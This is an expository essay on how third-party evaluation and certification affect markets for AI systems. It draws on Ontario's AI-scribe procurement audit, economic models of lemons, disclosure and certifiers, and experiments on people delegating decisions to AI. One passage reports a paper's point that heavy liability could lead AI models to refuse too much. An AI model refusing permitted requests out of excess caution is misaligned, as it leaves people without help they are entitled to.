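# Third-party evaluation and auditing of AI systems when buyers pay before safety is verified

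## Why buyers of AI systems pay before they can check safety

Third-party evaluators of AI are organisations that neither develop nor buy the system they evaluate. They may test the system or examine how its developer handles safety and security. An audit is a stricter evaluation in which the auditor, with access to non-public information, checks the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Evaluations and audits matter to buyers because companies, public bodies and individuals usually pay for an AI system before they know how safe or reliable it is, and some faults can stay hidden through years of use.

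In April 2025 Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, set up a list of approved vendors from which doctors and other health professionals could buy an "AI scribe", software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), bidders first declared that they met the requirements. The agency then scored them out of 530 points, and a vendor needed 371 to pass. A presence in Ontario was worth up to 159 points, and accurate notes up to 20. No criterion had a minimum score, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy, security controls and bias controls and still get onto the list.

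Medical professionals had already found errors in Supply Ontario's own test, in which they reviewed the notes each bidder's system produced from the same two simulated recordings. Of the 20 approved vendors' systems, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine included invented details, such as a referral for therapy that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

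Before a clinic signs a one-year contract with one of these vendors, it can see the price, the interface, the speed of the software, and any demonstration or scores the vendor provides. Over the following months it learns how often doctors have to correct notes, and whether the software copes with accents or with two people talking at once. It may never learn about other problems. A doctor in a hurry may sign a note that contains an invented line, and nobody will trace what followed. A security flaw has no visible effect until somebody exploits it, and the clinic may not notice even then.

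Rare errors are hard for a single buyer to see because it may go a year without one. If an AI scribe makes a dangerous mistake in one note out of 10,000, a clinic that produces 5,000 notes a year has about a 61% chance (0.9999^5,000) of going the whole year without such a mistake. A vendor with a thousand clinics of that size would have about 500 of these mistakes a year across its customers. If customers report even a few of them, the vendor has information about the scribe's errors that no single clinic can gather alone.

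Even so, buyers often pay first. Anthropic's *Credit Terms* allow the company to require advance payment for usage, and the credits are non-refundable. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* also describe prepaid credits, which customers can convert back to money only in limited cases. A careful buyer can start with a small sum, but the larger commitment is then fitting the system into its records and retraining its staff. The system may also change after the buyer has tried it. A June 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* allows the company to update its services periodically. These terms concern general-purpose models, but the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) made a similar point about Ontario's AI scribes, whose accuracy and data security can shift as vendors change the software.

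### Search, experience and credence

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as a shirt, before paying. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. They may be unable to judge a credence good even afterwards. For example, a visitor who takes a taxi across an unfamiliar city can't be sure that the driver chose the shortest route. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the search and experience categories to Phillip Nelson in 1970 and the credence category to Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973.

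An AI system doesn't fit into any one of these categories. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980), a survey of economists' work on how consumers learn about products, recommends applying such categories to a good's attributes instead of the whole good, which works much better for AI.

| Attribute of an AI system | When the buyer can judge it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Price, speed, interface | Before signing | Search |
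| Published test scores | Before signing, though their bearing on the buyer's own work shows only later | Search, then experience |
| Accuracy on everyday tasks | After weeks or months, if staff check the output | Experience |
| Rare but serious errors | Perhaps never | Credence |
| Undiscovered security flaws | When an expert finds one or an attacker uses it | Credence |
| Behaviour under deliberate attack | Only through skilled testing, or after a visible attack | Credence |

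*AI as a Credence Good* (2026) similarly separates price, interface and delay, which users can see, from reliability and the cost of errors, which they see imperfectly even after use. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use the term "credence good" more narrowly. For them, its central feature is that the customer does not know which quality he needs, as when a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment. AI buyers have this problem too. A clinic that pays for the most expensive model may not know whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

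How an attribute is classified also depends on the buyer. A hospital with its own testing staff can learn in a two-week trial what a family doctor learns over a year or never learns. Hospitals also differ from one another. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, of the US hospitals using machine learning in 2024, 70.7% evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and 56.9% evaluated them for bias. Only 58.1% evaluated and monitored models after putting them into use. Everyday accuracy is in principle an experience attribute, but for the remaining hospitals it was closer to a credence attribute.

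### How bad systems can drive out good ones

Hidden quality harms buyers who end up with a bad product, and it can also push good sellers out of the market, because buyers can't tell them from bad ones and won't pay them more. Economists call this adverse selection. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains it with used cars. Owners learn over time whether their car is a bad one (a "lemon", in American slang), but buyers can't tell. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, and at that price the owners of good cars would rather keep them.

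Invented figures carry the argument over to AI. Suppose a good scribe is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs its vendor $70,000 to supply, because the vendor pays for thorough testing and monitoring. A bad scribe is worth $40,000 to the hospital and costs $30,000 to supply. The hospital can't tell the two apart, but it knows the share of bad systems on offer; call that share *b*. If it cares only about averages, the most it will pay is

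highest price = $100,000 × (1 − *b*) + $40,000 × *b* = $100,000 − $60,000 × *b*

When 30% of systems are bad, the hospital will pay up to $82,000, and both kinds of vendor can sell. At 50%, its limit is $70,000, exactly the good vendor's cost. At 60%, the limit drops to $64,000, and the good vendor leaves because it would lose $6,000 on every contract. The hospital anticipates this, so it expects only bad systems and offers at most $40,000. Each good contract lost this way wastes $30,000, the difference between what the system was worth to the hospital and what it cost the vendor. If the hospital bargains the price below its limit, the good vendor leaves before the share of bad systems reaches 50%.

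With many grades of quality, the whole market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, the quality of cars runs evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality *p* or lower. The average car for sale has quality *p*/2 and is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody buys. Nobody buys at prices above 2 either.

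Akerlof's argument depends on the seller knowing more than the buyer. He shows that trade continues if both have the same estimate of each car's quality. This matters for AI because a developer may know as little as its customers about a flaw that nobody has found. A vendor with a good product won't withdraw it over a difference in quality that it can't see either.

The remaining problem in that case is moral hazard, a seller's incentive to spend less on quality when the buyer cannot observe the difference. In the example with 30% bad systems and a price of $82,000, the good vendor earns $12,000 per contract and the bad one $52,000. A good vendor that drops its testing gains $40,000, and the hospital cannot tell when it signs. If every vendor does the same, the price falls to $40,000 and each earns $10,000, compared with the $30,000 that a good vendor could earn by proving its quality and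 charging the full $100,000. Vendors can also save money by not looking for flaws. *AI as a Credence Good* reaches a similar result in a formal model of two competing AI firms. Under some conditions, the only stable outcome is that both offer the low-quality model, even though users and firms together would do better if one of them offered the high-quality one.

Real markets have some defences. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing, and a large AI developer has a brand to lose. A brand protects buyers because they can stop buying from a company that sells them a bad product. This works for faults they notice, but it should work much less well for the bottom half of the table above.

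The market for medical AI also doesn't seem to be collapsing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, against 32% in a survey a year earlier. Perhaps the systems are good enough that hospitals gain even after allowing for the bad ones. Or perhaps hospitals don't allow for the bad ones enough. This second explanation fits the experiments in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), where participants relied too much on AI when poor systems were common. Overconfident buyers would keep the market large while paying too much. That failure differs from the one Akerlof described, but better information would help with either.

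### Harm to people who did not buy

Better information helps less when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. If an AI scribe records the wrong drug, the clinic may face a complaint or a lawsuit, but the patient takes the drug. Patients are not party to the contract and usually have no say in choosing the vendor. The Auditor General of Ontario also describes a privacy breach at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, before the approved list existed. A former staff member's transcription tool, which the hospital had not approved, recorded patient information at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

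Suppose a further safeguard would add $20,000 a year to the price of an AI scribe. It would save the hospital $10,000 a year in expected legal costs and wasted time, and spare patients $50,000 in expected harm. The safeguard is worth having, since its total benefits exceed its price. But a hospital that counted only its own money would turn it down even if an evaluator had given it perfectly accurate information, so the safety problem would remain.

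Hospitals care about patients, and professional duty and the law give them further reason to, so the example overstates how far buyers' interests differ from victims' in medicine. The difference grows when victims have less connection to the buyer. If a criminal uses a general-purpose model to break into a company's network, that company may have no dealings with the developer or any of its paying customers. Buyers may even prefer less protection against such misuse, since filters that block dangerous requests sometimes block harmless ones and disrupt ordinary work. Customer demand, even when well informed, therefore does little to reduce this sort of risk. *AI as a Credence Good* draws a related distinction between certification, which helps through users who reward quality, and liability, which changes the firm's own costs.

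### Who evaluates, and what

In a first-party evaluation, the seller assesses its own system. In a second-party evaluation, the buyer or someone acting for the buyer assesses it. In a third-party evaluation, some other organisation does. Ontario's purchase involved all three, and each had its own weakness.

The agency relied heavily on first-party evidence, in this case the vendors' declarations about themselves. In *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (Healthy Debate, 2026), a group of Ontario doctors who use scribes considered this reliance on unverified claims the audit's most significant finding, ahead of the invented medical details that made the headlines.

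The test with two recordings was second-party evidence. Vendors ran the recordings on their own premises and sent in the notes with a signed statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and picked the best result. Clinicians found errors in the notes even though vendors had this opportunity.

The agency asked vendors for third-party evidence such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an outside auditor examines whether a vendor's controls over its data work as intended. ISO 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no such report or certificate. When a vendor supplied a SOC 2 report, the agency checked whether it was on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether the auditor had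 examined controls for AI risks.

Those documents wouldn't have revealed the wrong drug names in any case, because they concern the company. An evaluator can examine a model, a product or a company. The model is the trained system underlying the product, and evaluators may test what it can do and how it fails. The product is what the customer uses, and it combines the model with the seller's instructions, filters and links to other software. When evaluators examine a company, they look at practices such as how it guards data, handles incidents and tests updates before release.

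A favourable result for one of the three is only weak evidence about the others. A scribe vendor may build a careless product on another firm's excellent model, and a company with good security practices may sell software that invents referrals. Customers sometimes alter the product too. Richwine and colleagues found that 29% of hospitals using generative AI reported tools they had developed themselves, which the researchers think mostly means adapting commercial models, for example by rewriting the instructions. Buying directly from a developer involves fewer companies, but the customer still has to adapt the model. HIT Consultant (2026) reported in July that Sheba Medical Center had agreed to deploy OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare across its hospital network, where the hospitals still had to fit a general model to their own records and routines.

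To help a buyer, an evaluator must be able to find out what the buyer can't. Testing a scribe on two recordings will show that it often gets drug names wrong, but will almost never reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000 notes. The evaluator also needs a reason to report truthfully, which is in doubt when the company being evaluated chooses and pays the evaluator. Someone must then act on the report. In Ontario, clinicians found and recorded the errors, and the approved vendors averaged 12 points out of 20 for accuracy. But accuracy made up 4% of the total score, and all 20 vendors went onto the approved list. Supply Ontario has since agreed to set minimum thresholds in future AI purchases, but it rejected the Auditor General's advice to give security, bias and accuracy more weight.

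## What an honest evaluator can change in the market

Supply Ontario had evidence of errors and gave it little weight. Suppose instead that buyers take evidence seriously and an independent evaluator honestly publishes all its test results. The evaluator will still make mistakes, because a good system can fail a test by bad luck and a bad one can pass. How much a pass should change a buyer's mind depends on how often each mistake happens.

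### What a pass is worth

The buyer needs three numbers: the share of bad systems on offer (*b*), the share of good systems that pass (the true-pass rate) and the share of bad systems that pass (the false-pass rate). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

chance that a system with a pass is bad = (*b* × false-pass rate) / (*b* × false-pass rate + (1 − *b*) × true-pass rate)

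In the earlier invented example, an AI scribe is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital if good and $40,000 if bad, and 30% of scribes are bad. If 90% of good scribes and 20% of bad ones pass the evaluator's test, then out of 100 scribes, 63 good ones and 6 bad ones pass. A scribe that passes therefore has a 6 in 69 chance of being bad, or 8.7%. The most the hospital will pay for a scribe rises from $82,000 to about $94,800 if it passes and drops to about $53,500 if it fails.

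The hospital gains from the report only if the report changes what it buys. If vendors charge $82,000, a hospital that buys without a report breaks even on average. With a report, it buys only if the scribe passed, which happens 69% of the time, and gains about $12,800 each time it buys. The report is therefore worth about $8,820 a year, and it is worth less if vendors charge any other price. If they charged $50,000, even a scribe that failed would be worth buying, so the hospital could ignore the report.

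The same steps give a general ceiling on the report's value to the buyer:

most the report is worth = gap in value × (true-pass rate − false-pass rate) × *b* × (1 − *b*)

Here the gap in value is $60,000 and the difference between the two rates is 0.7. If every vendor stays in the market, the ceiling changes with the share of bad scribes as follows.

| Share of bad scribes | Hospital's limit without a report | Limit after a pass | Most the report is worth |
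|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $98,800 | $99,700 | $820 |
| 10% | $94,000 | $98,600 | $3,780 |
| 30% | $82,000 | $94,800 | $8,820 |
| 50% | $70,000 | $89,100 | $10,500 |
| 90% | $46,000 | $60,000 | $3,780 |
| 98% | $41,200 | $45,000 | $820 |

A report usually adds little when nearly all scribes are good, because the hospital can buy without one, or when nearly all are bad, because even a scribe that passes is probably bad. But it can be worthwhile in either market if the gap in value between good and bad scribes is large enough. If a bad scribe could cost the hospital $6 million instead of $60,000, the report would be worth up to about $82,000 in a market where 98% of scribes were good.

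The value of a pass depends on the false-pass rate, which is the share of bad products that pass. If 80% of bad scribes passed, a pass would lower the chance that a scribe is bad only from 30% to 28%. A buyer who sees a certificate without knowing this rate can't tell whether it reduces the risk a little or a lot.

Honest reports can also change which systems vendors offer. When 60% of scribes were bad, good vendors left because the hospital would not pay enough to cover their $70,000 cost. With the report, a scribe that passed has a 25% chance of being bad, so the hospital will pay up to $85,000 for it. Of every 40 good vendors, 36 can sell again, and each of their contracts creates $30,000 of value that was being lost.

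The report also reduces a vendor's incentive to skip testing. In the market with 30% bad scribes, a vendor that dropped its testing earned $52,000 per contract instead of $12,000. Suppose the hospital now pays its full limit for a scribe with a pass and $40,000 for one without, and vendors bear their costs only once they have a contract. A good vendor then earns about $22,300 on average and a bad one about $21,000, so careful work is slightly more profitable. If the false-pass rate were 30% instead of 20%, the bad vendor would again earn more, at $25,750 against $20,250. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, studied sellers who choose their own quality and found that a certifier raises it, but not to the level sellers would choose if buyers had full information.

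### Why sellers might publish the evidence themselves

Sellers usually decide whether to take a test and whether to publish the result. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers may still learn everything, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five vendors sell hospitals AI scribes worth $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 a year. Each vendor knows the value of its own scribe and can prove it for free. If all five stay silent, hospitals pay the average, $60,000, so the vendors of the two best scribes gain by publishing their proof. The remaining three scribes are worth $40,000 on average, so the vendor of the $60,000 scribe publishes too. The average then falls to $30,000, and the vendor of the $40,000 scribe publishes. Only the vendor of the $20,000 scribe stays silent, and hospitals can infer from its silence that its scribe is worth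 the least.

If AI markets worked this way, buyers would need evaluators only to confirm what developers chose to publish. Many markets don't work this way, and the survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) puts the question of why first among its theoretical issues.

The cost of testing is one obstacle. If a credible test costs $15,000, the three best vendors still pay for it. The $40,000 vendor doesn't, because it would gain only $10,000 by proving it is better than the worst vendor, so hospitals can't tell the bottom two apart.

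A more serious obstacle for AI is that sellers may have no evidence to publish. Asseyer and Weksler (2022), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, trace this point to a 1985 paper by Dye. Suppose that half the vendors at each level of quality have never tested their scribe. Silence may then mean a bad result or no result, and hospitals will pay about $51,400 for a scribe whose vendor is silent. A vendor that has tested its scribe and found it worth $40,000 therefore earns more by staying silent. An AI developer can often say truthfully that it hasn't looked for a particular flaw, and customers are unlikely to catch one that lies about this.

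Requiring sellers to publish every test result may discourage them from testing. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1985 result by Matthews and Postlewaite about a seller who starts out not knowing its own quality. If the seller may keep the result private, it takes the test and then discloses the result, because buyers would treat silence as a bad sign (a process called unravelling). If the law requires it to publish any result, it doesn't take the test. A disclosure rule for AI evaluations would therefore work better alongside a duty to run them.

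Buyers must also penalise vendors that disclose nothing, and often they don't. Ontario, for example, approved vendors that had supplied no security report or certificate. Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, could choose from 2011 whether to post their hygiene grades. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that restaurants posted their grade online after only 58% of inspections. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to post it, perhaps because they thought their reputation made it unnecessary. Hotz and Xiao (2006) add in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when a product has several attributes and buyers' tastes differ, a firm may withhold information about quality even if disclosure is free. AI models fit that description, since buyers weigh them on speed, price, accuracy and much else.

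### What a monopoly certifier would reveal

An evaluator funded by fees can be honest and still reveal little. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) found that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

The five vendors show how this can happen. A certifier offers them a certificate with no grade on it for $50,000, and all but the vendor of the worst scribe buy it. Hospitals realise this, so they pay $20,000 for the uncertified scribe and $70,000, the average value of the other four, for any certified one. After the fee, each certified vendor keeps $20,000, the same amount it would have received if it had declined the certificate. The certifier collects $200,000. Without the certifier, the five scribes would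 have sold for $60,000 each, so its income comes entirely from money the vendors would have kept. Hospitals have learned only which scribe is the worst.

Vendors pay because buyers would otherwise assume their product is the worst one. The certifier would earn less by publishing exact values. If it did so and charged every vendor the same fee, it could collect at most $90,000, by selling to the three best vendors at $30,000 each.

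In this example hospitals buy all five scribes with or without a certifier, so information only redistributes money. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) changes that assumption by letting buyers buy more of a product they believe to be good. Each seller also has only a private estimate of the chance that its product is good, and in the paper's running example this estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If a product known to be good yields a surplus of 1, a market with no information yields 1/4 on average, and a certifier can take all of that by selling a certificate that reveals nothing.

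The certifier can do better by offering the same empty certificate at many prices and letting buyers see which price each seller paid. More confident sellers pick higher prices, and buyers infer their confidence from the choice. This raises the total to 1/3, all of which the certifier keeps. A perfect test of every product would raise the total to 1/2. But a seller who is almost sure to fail will pay almost nothing for such a test, so the certifier could not charge for it and still have every seller take it. In this example, the most profitable menu includes no testing. In other versions of the model, the certifier does some testing but never gives every seller a fully revealing test.

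That is a discouraging result for AI, because the developer itself may not know about some of the most important flaws. A for-profit monopoly evaluator would have good reason to get developers to reveal what they already know, but much less reason to look for anything new. A charity or public institute with other aims need not behave this way.

A certifier can make money even when nobody knows the product's quality beforehand. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives the example of a plot of land worth 1 if the ground is stable and 0 if it isn't, with a 3/4 chance of being stable. An engineer sells the owner a perfectly accurate report. Builders can't see whether the owner has bought it, and the owner may hide a bad result. If builders expected no report, they would pay 3/4. The owner could then secretly buy one, receive 1 if the result was good, and hide it and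 still receive 3/4 if it was bad, for an average gain of 3/16 before the fee. The owner will therefore buy the report at any fee below 3/16, and builders, knowing this, will treat a missing report as a sign that the ground is unstable. The engineer can be sure of earning almost 1/4 by splitting the work into two reports, one on sinkholes and one on soil compaction.

The land still sells for 3/4 on average, so the owner usually pays for evidence that brings in no extra money. Haghpanah and colleagues (2020) conclude from a similar model that a profitable certification industry does not by itself show that buyers and sellers are better off. The same applies to a growing trade in AI evaluations.

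Competition among certifiers can give buyers more information. Suppose a rival offers each of the five vendors a certificate that shows its scribe's exact value, for $30,000. The vendor of the best scribe would keep $70,000 instead of $20,000, so it switches, and so do the next two. Hospitals now pay less for scribes with the old certificate, because the best scribes no longer carry it. Lizzeri found that such competition can lead to full revelation. Certifiers may also specialise. In the model from Fazeli (2019), *Competition in Certification Markets*, the leading certifier sets a high standard and its follower sets a minimal one, and buyers learn something from which of the two a seller chose. All this assumes that certifiers are honest. If rivals won customers by being lenient, competition would leave buyers with less information.

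A coarse certificate can inform the public better than exact grades, so it isn't always a sign of profiteering. The US Department of Energy's voluntary Energy Star label is a coarse certificate, since it indicates only that a product has met a standard. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) show in *Coarse Grades* that such labels can be more informative because they attract middling sellers who would otherwise stay out. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a very precise certificate leads the certifier to set a high fee that only some sellers pay. A less precise one can leave buyers knowing more because more sellers take it and publish the result.

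How evaluators charge also matters. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, US reformers proposed that credit rating agencies charge flat fees in advance, since an agency that earns more for a better grade has a reason to inflate it. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) show in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* that sellers of poor products won't pay an honest certifier a flat fee for a fully revealing certificate, so the certifier makes its grades vague enough that they will. If its fees varied with the grade, it could publish everything and earn just as much. Anyone designing fees for AI evaluators therefore has to weigh the risk of inflated grades under variable fees against the risk of vague grades under flat fees.

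### Sellers signal and buyers inspect

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) found that, with an honest certifier and a perfect test, buyers end up better informed when sellers pay for certification than when buyers do. This bears on a common complaint about audits, that the company under examination chooses and pays its own evaluator, because the obvious remedy is to have buyers pay.

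Their model has one seller, who knows whether its product is good, and one buyer, who doesn't. This example uses the scribe figures, with 60% of scribes bad, and assumes that vendors bear their costs before they quote a price. If the vendor pays for the test, the certifier can charge up to $30,000, the difference between what a good scribe is worth and what it costs. A good vendor takes the test and sells its scribe for $100,000. A bad vendor skips the test, which would reveal that its scribe is bad, and sells for $40,000. Only 40% of scribes are tested, but the hospital always knows what it is buying because only bad scribes lack a certificate.

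If the hospital pays for testing, an untested scribe could be good or bad. Good vendors quote a high price, and bad ones are tempted to bluff by quoting the same price. If the hospital tested every expensive scribe, no bad vendor would bluff and the tests would be a waste of money. If it never tested, every bad vendor would bluff. So the hospital tests some expensive scribes, and some bad vendors bluff. By Stahl and Strausz's formulas, a profit-seeking certifier charges $15,000 per test, and every good vendor and two thirds of the bad ones quote $70,000. A scribe offered at that price is equally likely to be good or bad, and the hospital orders a test 43% of the time. In 23% of all its dealings, the hospital unknowingly pays $70,000 for a bad scribe. In another 17%, it discovers a bluff and the sale falls through.

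The $15,000 fee is the most a report can be worth under the formula, which assumes a perfect test and even odds. Buyers will pay most for an inspection when they are most unsure, so a certifier that sells to them sets its fee to profit from their uncertainty. It would still rather sell to vendors, because if tests cost it nothing to run, it earns an average of $12,000 per vendor when vendors pay and about $5,100 when hospitals do.

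This result depends on the certifier being honest. Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier can commit to reporting truthfully, and they set aside auditor capture, in which findings come to serve the company under examination. For credit ratings, they conclude that switching to investor payment is justified only if capture is significantly worse when the issuer of the security pays. They also point out that a seller with a bad product would want to bribe the certifier no matter who ordered the test. Stiftung Warentest, the German consumer-testing organisation, used to get its samples from manufacturers, but now buys products off the shelf because it found that manufacturers had tampered with the samples.

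The seller also has to know more than the buyer. In the car industry, suppliers usually know their parts well, and they request about 80% of the tests on car modules. The argument applies well to the many things an AI developer knows about its model that customers don't, such as internal test results and past incidents. But it applies poorly to flaws the developer hasn't found, because buyers can no longer infer from a missing certificate that the seller has something to hide.

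Subsidies can reverse the ranking when tests are expensive to run but a government or donors let buyers have them well below cost. Buyers can then deter bluffing by testing only some of the time, which takes fewer tests. Stahl and Strausz use this argument to defend organisations such as Consumer Reports and Which?, which sell their findings to consumers.

### When only some buyers can read the certificate

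Unlike all these models, *AI as a Credence Good* does not assume that buyers understand the evidence. In its model, each of two firms chooses between a low-quality AI model and a more reliable one that is slower, costs more to run and requires a fixed investment. A firm with the reliable model can then pay for truthful certification, which only some users understand. That share grows as the firm spends more on certification. The other users see the price and the delay but give reliability no weight when they buy. Finally, the firms set prices, and users choose a firm partly for reasons unrelated to quality, such as already knowing its interface.

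The paper states its result in symbols, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the reliable model saves the average user $20 in errors, costs them $2 in delay and costs the firm $4 more to run. Society then gains $14 for each user who gets it, before subtracting the fixed investment. If 30% of users can read a certificate, the average user perceives a benefit of $6 (30% of $20), or $4 after subtracting the delay. That equals the extra running cost, so the firm earns nothing more by being reliable.

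Certification helps a little. Suppose familiarity with an interface is worth up to $10 to a user, and raising the share of readers from 30% to 37% costs 24 cents per user in the market, with each further point more expensive than the last. The firm then does best by spending the 24 cents. Before the fixed cost of reliability, this leaves it 23 cents per user better off than matching its rival's low quality, so it won't invest in reliability if the fixed cost is above 23 cents per user. If each firm expects the other to be reliable, both may invest at a fixed cost of up to 45 cents. Above that, the only stable outcome is that both sell the low-quality model. Yet users and firms together would gain from having one reliable model at any fixed cost up to about $7.11 per user. The paper calls the range from 45 cents to $7.11 the quality trap.

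The evaluator in this model is honest and exact, but the market still fails because most users don't reward what the evaluator found. Some of the model's assumptions may overstate the trap. It assumes that users who can't read certificates infer nothing when one firm has a certificate and the other doesn't, though that inference takes no technical skill. It also leaves out reputation. A hospital can hire someone to read an evaluation for it, so the trap should be worst for individuals and small clinics.

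One of the three remedies in the model is standard certificates, which use a common format and let users compare products. They raise the share of users who can read certificates. If that share rose from 30% to 60% in the example, a firm would invest in reliability at a fixed cost of up to $2.53 per user instead of 23 cents. Standard certificates influence firms only through buyers, so they do little where few buyers will ever understand the evidence.

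Liability works even if no users can read certificates. If selling the low-quality model added $6 per user to a firm's expected legal costs, the firm would again invest up to $2.53, the same as if another 30% of users had learned to read certificates, because 30% of $20 is $6. However, courts would have to trace harm to a particular provider, which is hard for some AI errors. Heavy liability could also discourage useful products or lead models to refuse too much, according to the paper.

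A minimum standard bans the low-quality model. In the example, society gains $14 per user and pays two fixed costs, so the ban is worthwhile if each is below $7. But the ban also applies to people who use AI for casual drafting. Reliability might save them only $5 each, less than the $6 it costs in delay and running costs, so the ban would make them worse off even with no fixed cost. The paper therefore favours minimum standards for uses where nearly every error is serious, such as medicine, and certification where buyers' needs differ. It also suggests reducing the liability of firms that earn a certificate by passing an audit. With an honest and accurate auditor, this would reward reliability twice, but a firm that passed by mistake would get the reduction too.

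## How buyers use quality information in experiments

Most of the models described so far assume that every buyer draws the right conclusion from a certificate, while *AI as a Credence Good* assumes that only some do. Several experiments have measured how buyers respond by having people, and sometimes AI models, choose between products of uncertain quality.

### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

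The experiment by Erlei and colleagues, in which people relied too much on AI when poor systems were common, is the closest to a market for AI. They recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could answer themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. (One sentence in the paper has bad systems *wrong* 15% of the time, but this doesn't fit the payoffs.)

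Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw each system's accuracy on a test. Every good system scored high (a true-pass rate of 100%), but so did a third of the bad ones (a false-pass rate of 33%), because a system trained on poor data can do well on a test and badly elsewhere. A final group of 30 people, who faced nine bad systems, also saw the quality of the training data, which was enough to identify every bad system.

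Nobody paid money for a system. The "price" of delegating was an opportunity cost, the 16.5 coins that a person with 55% accuracy would earn on average by answering alone. A good system earned 27 coins on average and a bad one 4.5. With three bad systems out of ten, picking one at random therefore gained

0.7 × 27 + 0.3 × 4.5 − 16.5 = 3.75 coins per decision

With accuracy labels, a participant could pick among the eight high-scoring systems, seven of which were good, and gain 7.69 coins. The other figures below were calculated the same way, with the paper's own figures in brackets.

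| Share of bad systems | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.75 (4.5) | 7.69 (8.79) | Not tested |
| 60% | −3 (−3) | 3 (3) | Not tested |
| 90% | −9.75 (−8.25) | −6.38 (−4.88) | 10.5 (12) |

Five of the seven printed figures don't follow from the stated parameters. Those in the bottom row would be right if the price were 15 coins instead of 16.5. The printed figures still have the correct sign in every cell, so the predictions about when people should delegate hold.

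A participant who cared only about average earnings, and was about 55% accurate, would delegate every decision when 30% of systems were bad and, without full information, none when 90% were bad. Actual behaviour varied much less. Across the groups with and without accuracy labels combined, people delegated 60% of decisions when 30% of systems were bad, 48% when 60% were bad and 33% when 90% were bad. In the worst market, a system picked at random was right only 22.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

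Accuracy labels had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. Labels raised earnings by 36.4 coins per block of ten decisions when 30% of systems were bad and by 23.8 coins when 60% were. When 90% were bad, the gain of 8 coins was not statistically significant. Labels also offset much of the loss from having more bad systems. Without labels, raising the share of bad systems from 30% to 60% reduced earnings by about 39 coins per block. People who had labels and faced 60% bad systems earned only 14 coins less than people who had no labels and faced 30%.

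The labels helped least in the worst market partly because they were least informative there. Three of the four high-scoring systems were bad, so even someone who chose only high-scoring systems would pick a bad one 75% of the time. Erlei and colleagues write that people in this market chose bad systems 55 percentage points too often, which is impossible if the benchmark is 75%, because the total would exceed 100%. They may have used the share of all ten systems that were bad but scored high, which was 30%. In that case people chose bad systems about 85% of the time, only ten points more than if they had chosen only high-scoring systems.

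Full information helped much more, raising earnings by 91.4 coins per block. People could always identify a system that was right 90% of the time, but they still delegated only 57.7% of decisions. Over the 30 decisions, they earned an average of 147 coins less than they would have with full delegation, a shortfall of about 18%. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI regardless of the label. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it tested full information on only 30 people in one kind of market.

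Participants also learned little from experience, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. Those who faced three bad systems overestimated the number, those who faced six or nine underestimated it, and their estimates barely improved. The experiment made learning harder than it often is in practice because it replaced the pool of systems after each decision, so participants couldn't stay with a good system the way a real customer could.

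### Certificates and warnings that changed little

In that experiment, people could compare ten systems and earn money by choosing well. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested certificates on people who could do neither. They asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group had a robo-advisor (software that invests on a client's behalf) with no information about its quality. A second had one certified as unbiased by a reliable agency, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it took the client's preferences into account. A fourth group had a certified human advisor.

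The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on trust or on the amount invested. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 in the reported comparison, but the researchers present this only as a descriptive difference. Telling participants afterward that their investment had succeeded or failed changed their trust substantially.

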